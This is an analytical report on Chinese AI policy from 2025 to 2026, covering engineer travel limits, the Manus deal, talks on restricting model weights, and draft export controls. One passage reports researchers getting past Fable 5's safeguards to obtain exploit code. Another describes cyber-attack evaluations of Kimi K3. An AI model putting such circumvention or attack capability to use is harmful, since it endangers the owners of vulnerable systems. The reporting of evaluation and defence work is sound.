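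Manus had built no language model, so the order cannot have been meant to keep Americans from getting a Chinese model's weights. Meta was buying a team, its software for directing other companies' models, and its customers. Gordon doubted that Manus was especially strategic and suspected that Beijing objected to the company's obvious attempt to become Singaporean. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, thought Beijing wanted to show that it would stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). The two readings are broadly compatible, because if Manus had succeeded, other startups could have taken the same route with more valuable technology.

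### Foreign money and deals abroad

The NDRC also acted on investments much smaller than a takeover. According to The Next Web, in late April 2026 the NDRC and several other agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American money in coming funding rounds unless they had clearance. Gordon, relying on an earlier Bloomberg report, wrote only that Beijing was considering an approval rule and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings. The difference may have mattered little to the companies, since few would sign with an American fund while officials were still deciding.

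In early June the authorities issued new rules on overseas investment. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described the rules as sweeping and said they tightened control of deals abroad involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The Manus order had relied on the power to review foreign investment in China, so rules on overseas deals give officials a second way to intervene, possibly before a company that has moved its technology abroad finds a foreign buyer.

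Three people told Reuters that China had already investigated Manus and other AI companies that had moved abroad, to find out whether they had broken export control laws. One source also said that officials had raised the idea of limiting who may fund Chinese AI startups. They raised it at talks in the summer of 2026 that were mainly about restricting access to the models.

Moonshot was considering moving its legal home from overseas back to mainland China, The Next Web reported. Companies incorporated abroad expected more trouble getting approval to list their shares in China. Gordon thought some founders would instead set up abroad from the beginning, before they had any Chinese technology or staff for Beijing to claim.

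None of these measures bars a company from publishing weights, but they may still affect its decision. A startup that gives away its best model needs funding from elsewhere to build the next one. If it loses American investors and can't replace them in China, it has a stronger reason to keep the weights private and sell access.

### DeepSeek looks for outside investors

DeepSeek had avoided this problem because High-Flyer paid for everything. In February 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's sudden fame had led it to consider raising outside money for the first time. Zhejiang's screening of investors, reported a month later, therefore began at about the same time.

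In April 2026 Tencent and Alibaba were discussing an investment that would value DeepSeek at more than $20 billion, according to four people cited in The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation*. DeepSeek was able to seek this higher price because the first discussions had drawn so much interest.

Tencent and Alibaba are private companies, so their interest is not evidence that a state fund took part, and a report of talks does not show who eventually invested. DeepSeek had institutional investors by July, as some of them had vouched for the leaked transcript of Liang's May talk, but the reports about the transcript did not establish whether any were state-owned. State money would not be unusual, since Z.ai already has some.

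Who invests in DeepSeek matters because Liang's case for openness depends on investors accepting less than the maximum profit. A state fund might be willing to wait for profit but still want a say in what DeepSeek publishes. Alibaba might have conflicting interests, since it sells a closed model that competes with DeepSeek's free ones but also runs a cloud business that can host them.

### What a travel restriction protects

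Holding an engineer's passport can protect knowledge even when anyone can download the engineer's work, because the weights and papers leave out a great deal. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to apply R1's published method, they had to work out missing details. One of R1's engineers could have saved them much of that effort in an afternoon. Engineers also remember many failed experiments that no paper mentions.

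Staff also know the company's plans. A researcher at DeepSeek may know what the next model can do, when it will be ready and which chips it needs. Even the number of chips DeepSeek owns is valuable, because outsiders still disagree about it and American officials who enforce chip controls would like to know it.

Liang considers DeepSeek's staff its lasting advantage. A foreign company that hires one of them gets that person's future ideas as well as past ones, and DeepSeek can't make up for the loss by being open about R1 or V4. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* argued similarly that open models spread Chinese technical standards abroad, while the sale of a company hands over its people, plans and control. It also claimed that exporting models has no strategic downside, which goes too far because competitors can build on them. Still, the distinction between sharing models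 and losing the people who make them explains how Beijing could praise open source while confining those people.

Secrecy only partly explains the controls. An engineer in Hangzhou can leak information by phone or file transfer, so stopping a trip removes only some chances to leak. The strongest evidence in the record for a fear of leaks is the duty to report whom one met abroad. The advice of early 2025 also fits a fear of arrest, because it concerned the United States and its allies, where a repeat of the Meng case was most likely. Fear of arrest explains the 2026 approval rule less well, because the rule covers overseas travel in general, including to countries unlikely to arrest a Chinese engineer at the request of the United States.

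Fear of losing staff explains more of the later measures. Most spouses and children know nothing about training a language model, and there would seldom be a reason to arrest them, but an engineer whose family needs permission to leave China will find it much harder to take a job in California. Fear of foreign takeover explains the screening of DeepSeek's investors and the Manus order, and in both cases the staff were a large part of what a buyer would get.

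These controls may drive away some of the people they are supposed to keep. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may now leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough for the list. According to Nusca, Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. If Liang is right that publishing helps to keep engineers, a government that wants them to stay has a reason to let DeepSeek go on publishing.

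So far the Chinese government has let AI developers keep publishing. After the passport reports of March 2025, DeepSeek published more details of R1's training in *Nature* and released the weights of V4 with a long technical report. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max less than three months after Bloomberg listed it among the companies whose staff needed approval to travel. Officials who can stop engineers from travelling could presumably also have blocked these releases, but there is no sign that they tried.

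## Talks on restricting China's most advanced models, May to August 2026

By mid-2026 Chinese officials could stop an engineer from leaving the country and undo the sale of a startup, but people abroad could still download Chinese models. Between May and August, lawyers and officials discussed whether to limit that access. At the time, they were worried about a powerful American model that China could not get.

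### Chinese alarm at Mythos

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to S&P Global (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that, in one assessment, the model wrote working attack code at the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

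China uses much of the same software, but Anthropic does not sell to China. Two people familiar with the government's thinking told Reuters that officials were deeply worried about Mythos's ability to exploit such flaws and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests (The Straits Times). By August, according to Bloomberg's sources, officials were drafting possible responses, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. The Next Web pointed out that sanctions would barely hurt Anthropic, which has no business in China.

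At a conference in Beijing in June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and warned that it "must not be left solely in the hands of others". He feared "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while China lacked the same ability. He argued that China needed an equivalent as a deterrent. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* translated much of the speech.

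Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body, as Quartz (2026) noted. He also had a commercial interest, and used the speech to present two 360 products, one that finds flaws and one that automates defence. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, he said the first had found 3,432 flaws and the government had confirmed 105 of them. He put Chinese models 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones and said 360 made up for the gap with security expertise and automated tools.

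Zhou was asking China to build a model like Mythos but did not say whether it should be published. Publishing it would weaken its value as a deterrent, because American companies could use it to find and repair their own flaws. Criminals could also use it against Chinese targets. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, expected a Chinese model of this class before the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai publishes the weights of its flagship models, so officials had only months to decide how to handle such a release.

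### The American order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from both models, which led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's foreign employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

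The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same task, every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company was already offering them.

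Washington relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but left the restrictions on Fable in place, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add others.

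Zhou saw the order as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly on these abilities. The return of Fable slightly weakens his case, but the continued limits on Mythos support it. The order also gave Beijing a recent precedent for treating access to a model as an export. Chinese lawyers had already discussed restricting models in May, so the idea cannot have come from the order.

### The lawyers' three tiers

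In May the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the regulation of open-source AI. An official journal of the court published a summary. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed sorting the technology into three tiers:

- For basic, general-purpose technology, the developer would only file a notice with regulators.
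- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls.
- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only in a limited way and within a strictly controlled circle.

Reuters attributed the scheme to the participants in general and described the top tier as models barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. The scheme was a proposal by legal experts that appeared in a court journal, not a policy of the court or the government.

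The scheme works only if someone can tell a frontier model from a dangerous one before release. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that regulators without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities would get some cases wrong, and that a wrongly approved open model would spread worldwide. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, suggested a more specific test, a list of models whose weights developers may not publish. The list would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last criterion would cover almost every strong coding model, since finding flaws is a normal part of programming.

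Gu Lingyun, of Peking University, said weights are hard to trace once others have copied and modified them. But he also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. A ban on all open release would therefore have drawbacks for the Chinese state too, which may be why the lawyers preferred tiers.

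Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was "converging" on this tiered approach. They cited several scholars and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, which explained the idea to a general audience in late July. They acknowledged that no law yet contained it. Their evidence is enough to call tiers the leading proposal, but it does not show that the officials who would run such a system had agreed to it.

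### What officials discussed with the companies

MOFCOM's talks matter more because the ministry administers export controls. On 7 July Reuters reported that over the previous month the ministry had led meetings with major technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and NDRC officials attended. None of them answered Reuters' questions.

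Three people told Reuters that the talks covered overseas access to the companies' models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits under discussion would apply to closed as well as open models. Only one said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two said the scope was still under discussion and the limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not find out how the restrictions would work or whether they would take effect (The Straits Times).

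Later summaries made the talks sound more advanced than Reuters had reported. CNAS wrote that the options at the ministry's meetings went as far as barring public release. Reuters attributed that option to the lawyers' roundtable and presented it only as a hint of what officials might do.

The Financial Times added details on 21 July, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to Tom's Hardware, MOFCOM had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of important training data out of China and stopping foreign users from downloading model weights. The government was also considering whether to ban Chinese chip designers from having their chips made abroad, for example by Taiwan's TSMC. Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) reported that the plans included ways to stop Western companies from buying advanced Chinese technology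 firms, citing Meta's attempt to buy Manus as an example.

The chip proposal has a similar logic to the one on weights. A foreign factory can't make a chip without its design, which officials want to keep. But Chinese AI companies are already short of chips, and losing access to foreign factories could worsen the shortage. If Webster is right that the shortage is one reason startups give weights away, the chip rule would give them more reason to do what the weights rule would forbid.

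A rule that stopped only foreigners from downloading weights would be hard to enforce. A website can check where visitors are or ask for identification, but anyone in China who has the weights can copy them to a server abroad. To make the rule work, officials would have to limit domestic downloads to people and companies they trust, and the models would then no longer be open in the ordinary sense. A rule restricting foreigners' access to hosted models would be easier to enforce.

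The reports leave the officials' motive uncertain. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw growing concern about the hacking abilities of China's own models (*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026). Reuters' sources, however, described fear of an American model, and the proposals they mentioned would mainly protect technology. Penalties for leaks make sense if a government wants to keep a lead or conceal a weakness, but they do little to make a model safer for the public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies also wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that it was unclear whether the talks came from worry about AI's behaviour or about the loss of know-how.

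MOFCOM announced no decision during these months. On 16 October it published a formal proposal that covers 23 AI technologies but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Xi's speech of 17 July

Ten days after Reuters' report, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official translation of his speech, is less decisive about whether China would stay open than many people took the speech to be.

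In the first of his four main points, on openness and innovation, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He argued for this on economic grounds, describing AI as a new engine of growth that he wanted to modernise old industries and create new ones. He did not mention weights, downloads or exports, and encouraging open source is compatible with making an exception for the most powerful models.

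His second point was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. At the end he called for better measures against "loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier time Xi had applied that phrase specifically to AI. She cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

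Xi also said that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, presumably referring to American restrictions. The remark was awkward so soon after his own officials had reportedly discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

His concrete promises to developing countries were 5,000 training places over five years, new centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China could keep all of them without publishing another frontier model.

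Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, took the speech to mean that China wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noticed that safety, which used to come near the end of such speeches, was now prominent. She thought Chinese leaders had treated the dangers of powerful models as remote while their own models lagged, and could no longer do so.

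Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before Xi spoke, and it published the weights on 27 July. MOFCOM's discussions with the other companies, whatever they covered, had not stopped the release of China's most capable open model.

### Webster on what would change officials' minds

Webster connected Xi's two demands to a 2014 slogan in which Xi called security "a precondition of development" and development the foundation of security. Chinese officials accept that the two can conflict but insist on having both. Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance them, so he asked which dangers could lead them towards restricting model weights.

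Webster doubted that fear of dissent would lead China to restrict its most advanced models, although outsiders often suggest it. Anyone who wants to reach many Chinese citizens has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what people write, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI helped produce it. Chinese developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and the best models need very expensive hardware. Webster added that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

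Webster's conclusion holds, although the points about hardware and training are the weaker part of this argument. A small model can write political leaflets well on one graphics card, and users can remove its political restraints through further training. But a dissident still has to distribute the leaflets, and the state's surveillance of distribution is as strong as ever.

Biological and chemical weapons worried him more. If someone demonstrated, preferably in a laboratory, that a model could help design a dangerous pathogen, China's leaders might act quickly. Even then, they could choose a measure short of a ban, such as requiring developers to remove key information from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the information protects open-weight models better, because users can undo refusal training more easily than they can add knowledge the model never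 had.

Webster also thought it was useful for China to be behind. People in Silicon Valley commonly believed that leading Chinese open models were about six months behind American ones. Chinese experts told him that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, and Chinese officials might believe they would have time to block the next Chinese release or require a fix.

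Webster thought cyberattacks could well be a reason for a clampdown, but evidently not yet a sufficient one. To harm China in a new way, attackers would need the skill and computing power to use the model, a reason to attack, and a task for which existing open models and ordinary hacking tools were not enough. He expected officials to respond when these conditions were met together, rather than to a high test score alone.

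He ended by saying that people who ask why Beijing has not banned open weights assume it should have wanted to, and may misunderstand how Chinese leaders think. The warning is fair, but MOFCOM's meetings are evidence that at least some officials were considering limits.

### How dangerous Kimi K3 was

The best public evidence on the cyber risk comes from joint tests of Kimi K3 by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

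The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It has to make the program crash, then read and change its memory, then take control of which instructions the program runs, and finally run any code, which gives an attacker control of the target. The test does not measure whether a model can find flaws, the ability that made Mythos famous.

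The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the model a foothold in the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not stated |
| V8 flaws turned into full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
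| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in this field a month earlier, but clearly worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers face in the American models.

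The single complete attack deserves attention, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A model with a 10% success rate will still probably succeed at least once in ten attempts. The 10% figure is uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests.

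A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it access. They called the results preliminary. They had run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

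China has plenty of small companies with weak defences, so Beijing was accepting some risk to its own economy as well as to foreigners. The added danger was still modest, because four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack and Kimi K3 did not take full control of any of the browser targets. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because hardly anyone has the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, the only one that does, has better models. The engineer underrates the criminals who could rent Kimi K3 from a careless cloud company. But officials may well have agreed with the engineer, if they considered Kimi K3 individually at all, and nobody has reported that they did.

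Officials could take less comfort from Chinese developers being behind. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a UK AISI analysis which found that open models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in cyber capability during 2026. The closer Chinese developers come to the frontier, the less time officials have to learn from an American accident before a Chinese company publishes a model with the same abilities.

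## The October 2026 draft export controls and their effect on open releases

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed adding the largest language models to China's export catalogue. A developer would need a licence before releasing such a model openly, but the ministries promised to grant licences almost automatically to those who apply. The effect on open releases depends mainly on how the ministries keep that promise.

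### The export catalogue and the TikTok sale

Chinese law divides technology into three groups for export. Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They may export anything else without a licence, but must register the contract. Each item's code in the catalogue ends in J if the item is prohibited (*jinzhi*) or X if it is restricted (*xianzhi*).

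A company can export technology without shipping goods, for example by selling a patent to a foreign firm, licensing a secret process or sending engineers to teach a customer how to use one. If the technology is restricted, the company must first describe it to officials, who have 30 working days to decide whether it may begin serious negotiations. Once the company has signed a contract, officials have another 15 working days to decide whether to grant the licence. The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, and officials can refuse at either stage.

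The catalogue attracted little attention abroad until August 2020, when President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the interested buyers. On 28 August, during the negotiations, the two ministries published their first revision of the catalogue since 2008. One new restricted item was technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis". That describes the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, although the ministries did not mention the company.

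ByteDance said two days later that it would comply, and in September it applied for a licence. Buyers now had to consider whether they wanted TikTok without its algorithm. The sale stalled, partly because American courts blocked Trump's ban on the app and partly because he lost the election that November. Chinese officials had gained a say in the deal by adding one general item to a list, without having to announce a refusal.

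### A draft list and a duty already in force

Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [MOFCOM], 2026) contains an order and a proposed list of new catalogue items. The list covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. The proposed bans and licence requirements have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final version.

The order took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any technology on the draft list. It has to do so in four situations:

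- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM has expressly told it to register for some other reason.

Exports begun before 16 October but still unfinished also count. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

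An open release seems to count as licensing for use abroad, since a licence such as MIT's gives permission to everyone in the world. But the registration form was clearly not designed for open releases. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of the export, while an open model has no particular recipient and usually no price. The form fits a sale like that of Manus to Meta much better. If a foreign company bought a Chinese startup whose technology was on the list, the change of control alone would require registration.

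Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer on the official documents, stresses that registration is not a licence. The company supplies information, but the announcement does not provide for officials to decide whether the export may go ahead. It also sets no penalty for failing to register. But a developer that registers an unreleased model tells the state what it plans to publish and when, which gives officials time to object by other means.

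### What the ministries want to ban or restrict

The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The table lists the AI items that matter most here, drawn from Token Runner's reading of the annex, the spokesperson's examples and a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the post.

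| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models above set levels of computation, size or rank | Restricted |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
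| Advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps per task, 60 agents at once and 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

China's 2021 Data Security Law defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" is the next level down, and officials define it sector by sector. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) paraphrased the ban as covering models trained with "national key sensitive data".

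An ordinary chatbot trained on web pages and books should not contain core data. Outsiders would find this hard to check because Chinese developers do not publish their training data, but officials can ask to inspect the data under the 2023 rules on generative AI. The risk is greater for a developer that trained a model for a ministry or a state power company. If it used core data, it could not export the model under any licence.

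The item on malicious code could apply more widely. The spokesperson said that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors". A program built to produce constantly changing viruses clearly falls under the ban. A general-purpose model that can write a virus on request is a harder case, because nearly every strong coding model has some of this ability. Kimi K3, for example, has completed a simulated attack on a company network. If officials applied the item to such models, the models could not receive the promised automatic licences, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed. Nobody has reported that officials read the item this broadly.

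The draft controls would restrict technology for finding software flaws rather than ban it, probably because defenders need to find flaws in order to repair them. But the same model may have both the restricted and the banned capabilities, so a developer would want to know which of the two items applied before publishing the weights.

### Three tests for a restricted model

A large model counts as restricted if it passes any one of three tests, according to Token Runner:

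1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. It ranks among the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the first figure, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. His administration used it again in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. MOFCOM's spokesperson said China had drawn on international practice, but the draft is stricter on open models than the American rule was, because it would require a licence for a new release.

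The size test is the easiest to apply. The draft does not name any models, but *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) identified Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as having more than 2 trillion weights. Developers can also easily stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls below it, and a company that expected trouble getting a licence could limit its model to 1.9 trillion.

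The ranking test is much less predictable. Dozens of public evaluations cover coding, mathematics, images and conversation, and a model may be third on one and thirtieth on another. Its position also changes as competitors release new models, so a developer could escape the test by waiting a few months. Some ranking sites can test a model only once people have access to it, so a developer that publishes the weights on the first day could not know its rank on those sites beforehand. Moonshot and Alibaba usually sell hosted access for a week or two first, so they would know their rank before posting the weights.

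None of the three tests measures how dangerous a model is. A very large model counts as restricted even if its developer removed hacking data from its training. A small model that is unusually good at chemistry is restricted only if it ranks highly or its training included important data. The lawyers' proposals in May were at least partly about what a model could help someone do. The ministries instead chose numbers and rankings, which are easier for companies to check but fit a policy of protecting valuable technology better than one of preventing accidents.

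### What they would let through

The ministries would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports this in its subheading, along with the proposed restrictions on models above 2 trillion weights. R1, V4 and Kimi K3 would therefore fall outside the controls. The state gives up no control by exempting them, since it could not recall them anyway.

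A new open release, by contrast, is among several kinds of AI export that the spokesperson said would qualify for an automatic licence or similar help, so that companies could "basically" export as soon as they report. The others include building and running one's own computing centre abroad, doing joint research with foreign resources, helping to write international standards and having chips made abroad. The last is at least a retreat, since three months earlier the government had reportedly considered banning chip designers from using foreign factories.

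New scientific papers are not on the spokesperson's list, though he ended it with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". This omission could matter to DeepSeek, which publishes its methods at length. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) counted training methods for large models among the areas the controls cover. A paper describing a restricted method for the first time would almost certainly not be public yet when its authors sent it to a foreign journal. Unless MOFCOM tells them to, they probably do not need to register it for now, because a paper neither transfers ownership nor licenses anything.

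The controls on models do not cover hosted access, so a Chinese company could offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app, a website or online software without an export licence. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would not need a licence either. The spokesperson said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

### How the rules would apply to four cases

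DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, shows how high the computing threshold is. Its training took about six operations per active weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The computation threshold of 10²⁶ is about 30 times what V3's training used. V3 has 671 billion weights, a third of the size threshold. R1's extra training added about 5% to V3's computing time, too little to reach the computation threshold. Neither model would count as restricted on computation or size.

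However, the ranking test could have applied to R1. In January 2025, the model reached the top three on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking based on users' votes. If the draft had been in force then, DeepSeek would probably have needed a licence for the release that made the company famous. It doesn't need one now because R1 has been public for almost two years.

The calculation also shows why the size test matters more than the computing test for Chinese developers. Their mixture-of-experts designs keep the number of operations down. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active weights, so Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶:

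10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is more than five times the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Alibaba has not said how many tokens it used, but knowing that its model has 2.4 trillion weights is enough to answer the question.

A new model with 3 trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would be restricted because of its size, and it would not yet be public technology. Once the catalogue is in force, its developer would have to apply for and receive an automatic licence before posting the weights. Posting them would make the model public technology, and anyone could then send further copies abroad without a licence. Officials could therefore stop an open release only before it happens. While the catalogue remains a draft, the developer has to register but does not need a licence.

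A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through an API needs no export licence as long as the model runs in China. Many companies prefer to serve foreign customers from nearby data centres, because answers arrive faster and some customers do not want their data in China. That requires copying the weights abroad, and the spokesperson said the controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas. An automatic licence would be available for companies that use their own cloud, as Alibaba could, because he considered the risk there fairly manageable. It is less clear how the controls would apply to a startup that rents servers from a foreign company.

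Finally, a foreign bank may want the model on its own servers to keep its data in-house. The bank can download the weights if they are already public, but otherwise the developer has to send them, and this is the export the ministries most clearly want to control. The spokesperson offered no automatic licence for it, so the developer would presumably have to go through the ordinary procedure, which includes nine weeks of official steps, and might be refused.

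The draft thus restricts selling a model to one customer more than releasing it to everybody. This makes more sense if officials value the worldwide use of Chinese models and mainly want to monitor private deals than if they want to keep Chinese technology in China, since every competitor can get published weights. It also gives developers a modest new reason to publish, because a company whose foreign customers insist on running models themselves could release the weights once instead of applying for a licence for each customer.

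### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have gone through the new procedure. Yuyuan Tantian reported late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that both had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Next Web had not verified the post at the time of publication. The evidence is better for MiniMax, which told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some of its models for open release and overseas licensing, as Token Runner noted.

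According to 财联社, MiniMax's registration covers "some recently released and upcoming models". A company can therefore register a model before releasing it. Neither company is known to have said which of the draft's items applied to its models. MiniMax may have registered as a precaution, since exporters have to judge for themselves whether the items apply and a needless registration has little downside.

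Yuyuan Tantian's reference to "rights" is a little worrying for developers, because the announcement only requires a company to register. If officials treat a completed registration as permission, they can withhold permission by not completing the registration. The wording may have been careless. The post was clearly meant to reassure, and it also said that AI companies could carry on business as usual.

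Businesspeople quoted by 财联社 were pleased. An analyst at a large brokerage said that legal risk had made some foreign customers hesitant about Chinese models, and that it was now clearer how general-purpose open models could be released abroad. The founder of a startup that sells to foreign businesses said that small companies had held back because they had to guess what was allowed. Both comments are reasonable, but the two registered companies are large and well known, and a small developer without lawyers may find the same form more difficult.

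### Protection for open models, or a veto

Officials and state media present the draft as compatible with openness. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) described it as a sign that China would protect core technologies while "remaining committed to high-level openness". The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country used mainly to import technology and now exports it too, so the list needs regular updates.

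The draft gives this view some support. The ministries did not forbid foreigners from downloading new weights, an option that MOFCOM had reportedly raised with companies in July. They exempted everything already published and offered their simplest procedure to new open releases. The spokesperson also said the ministries had listened to the main companies beforehand, which may explain why the draft is much milder than the measures reported from the talks.

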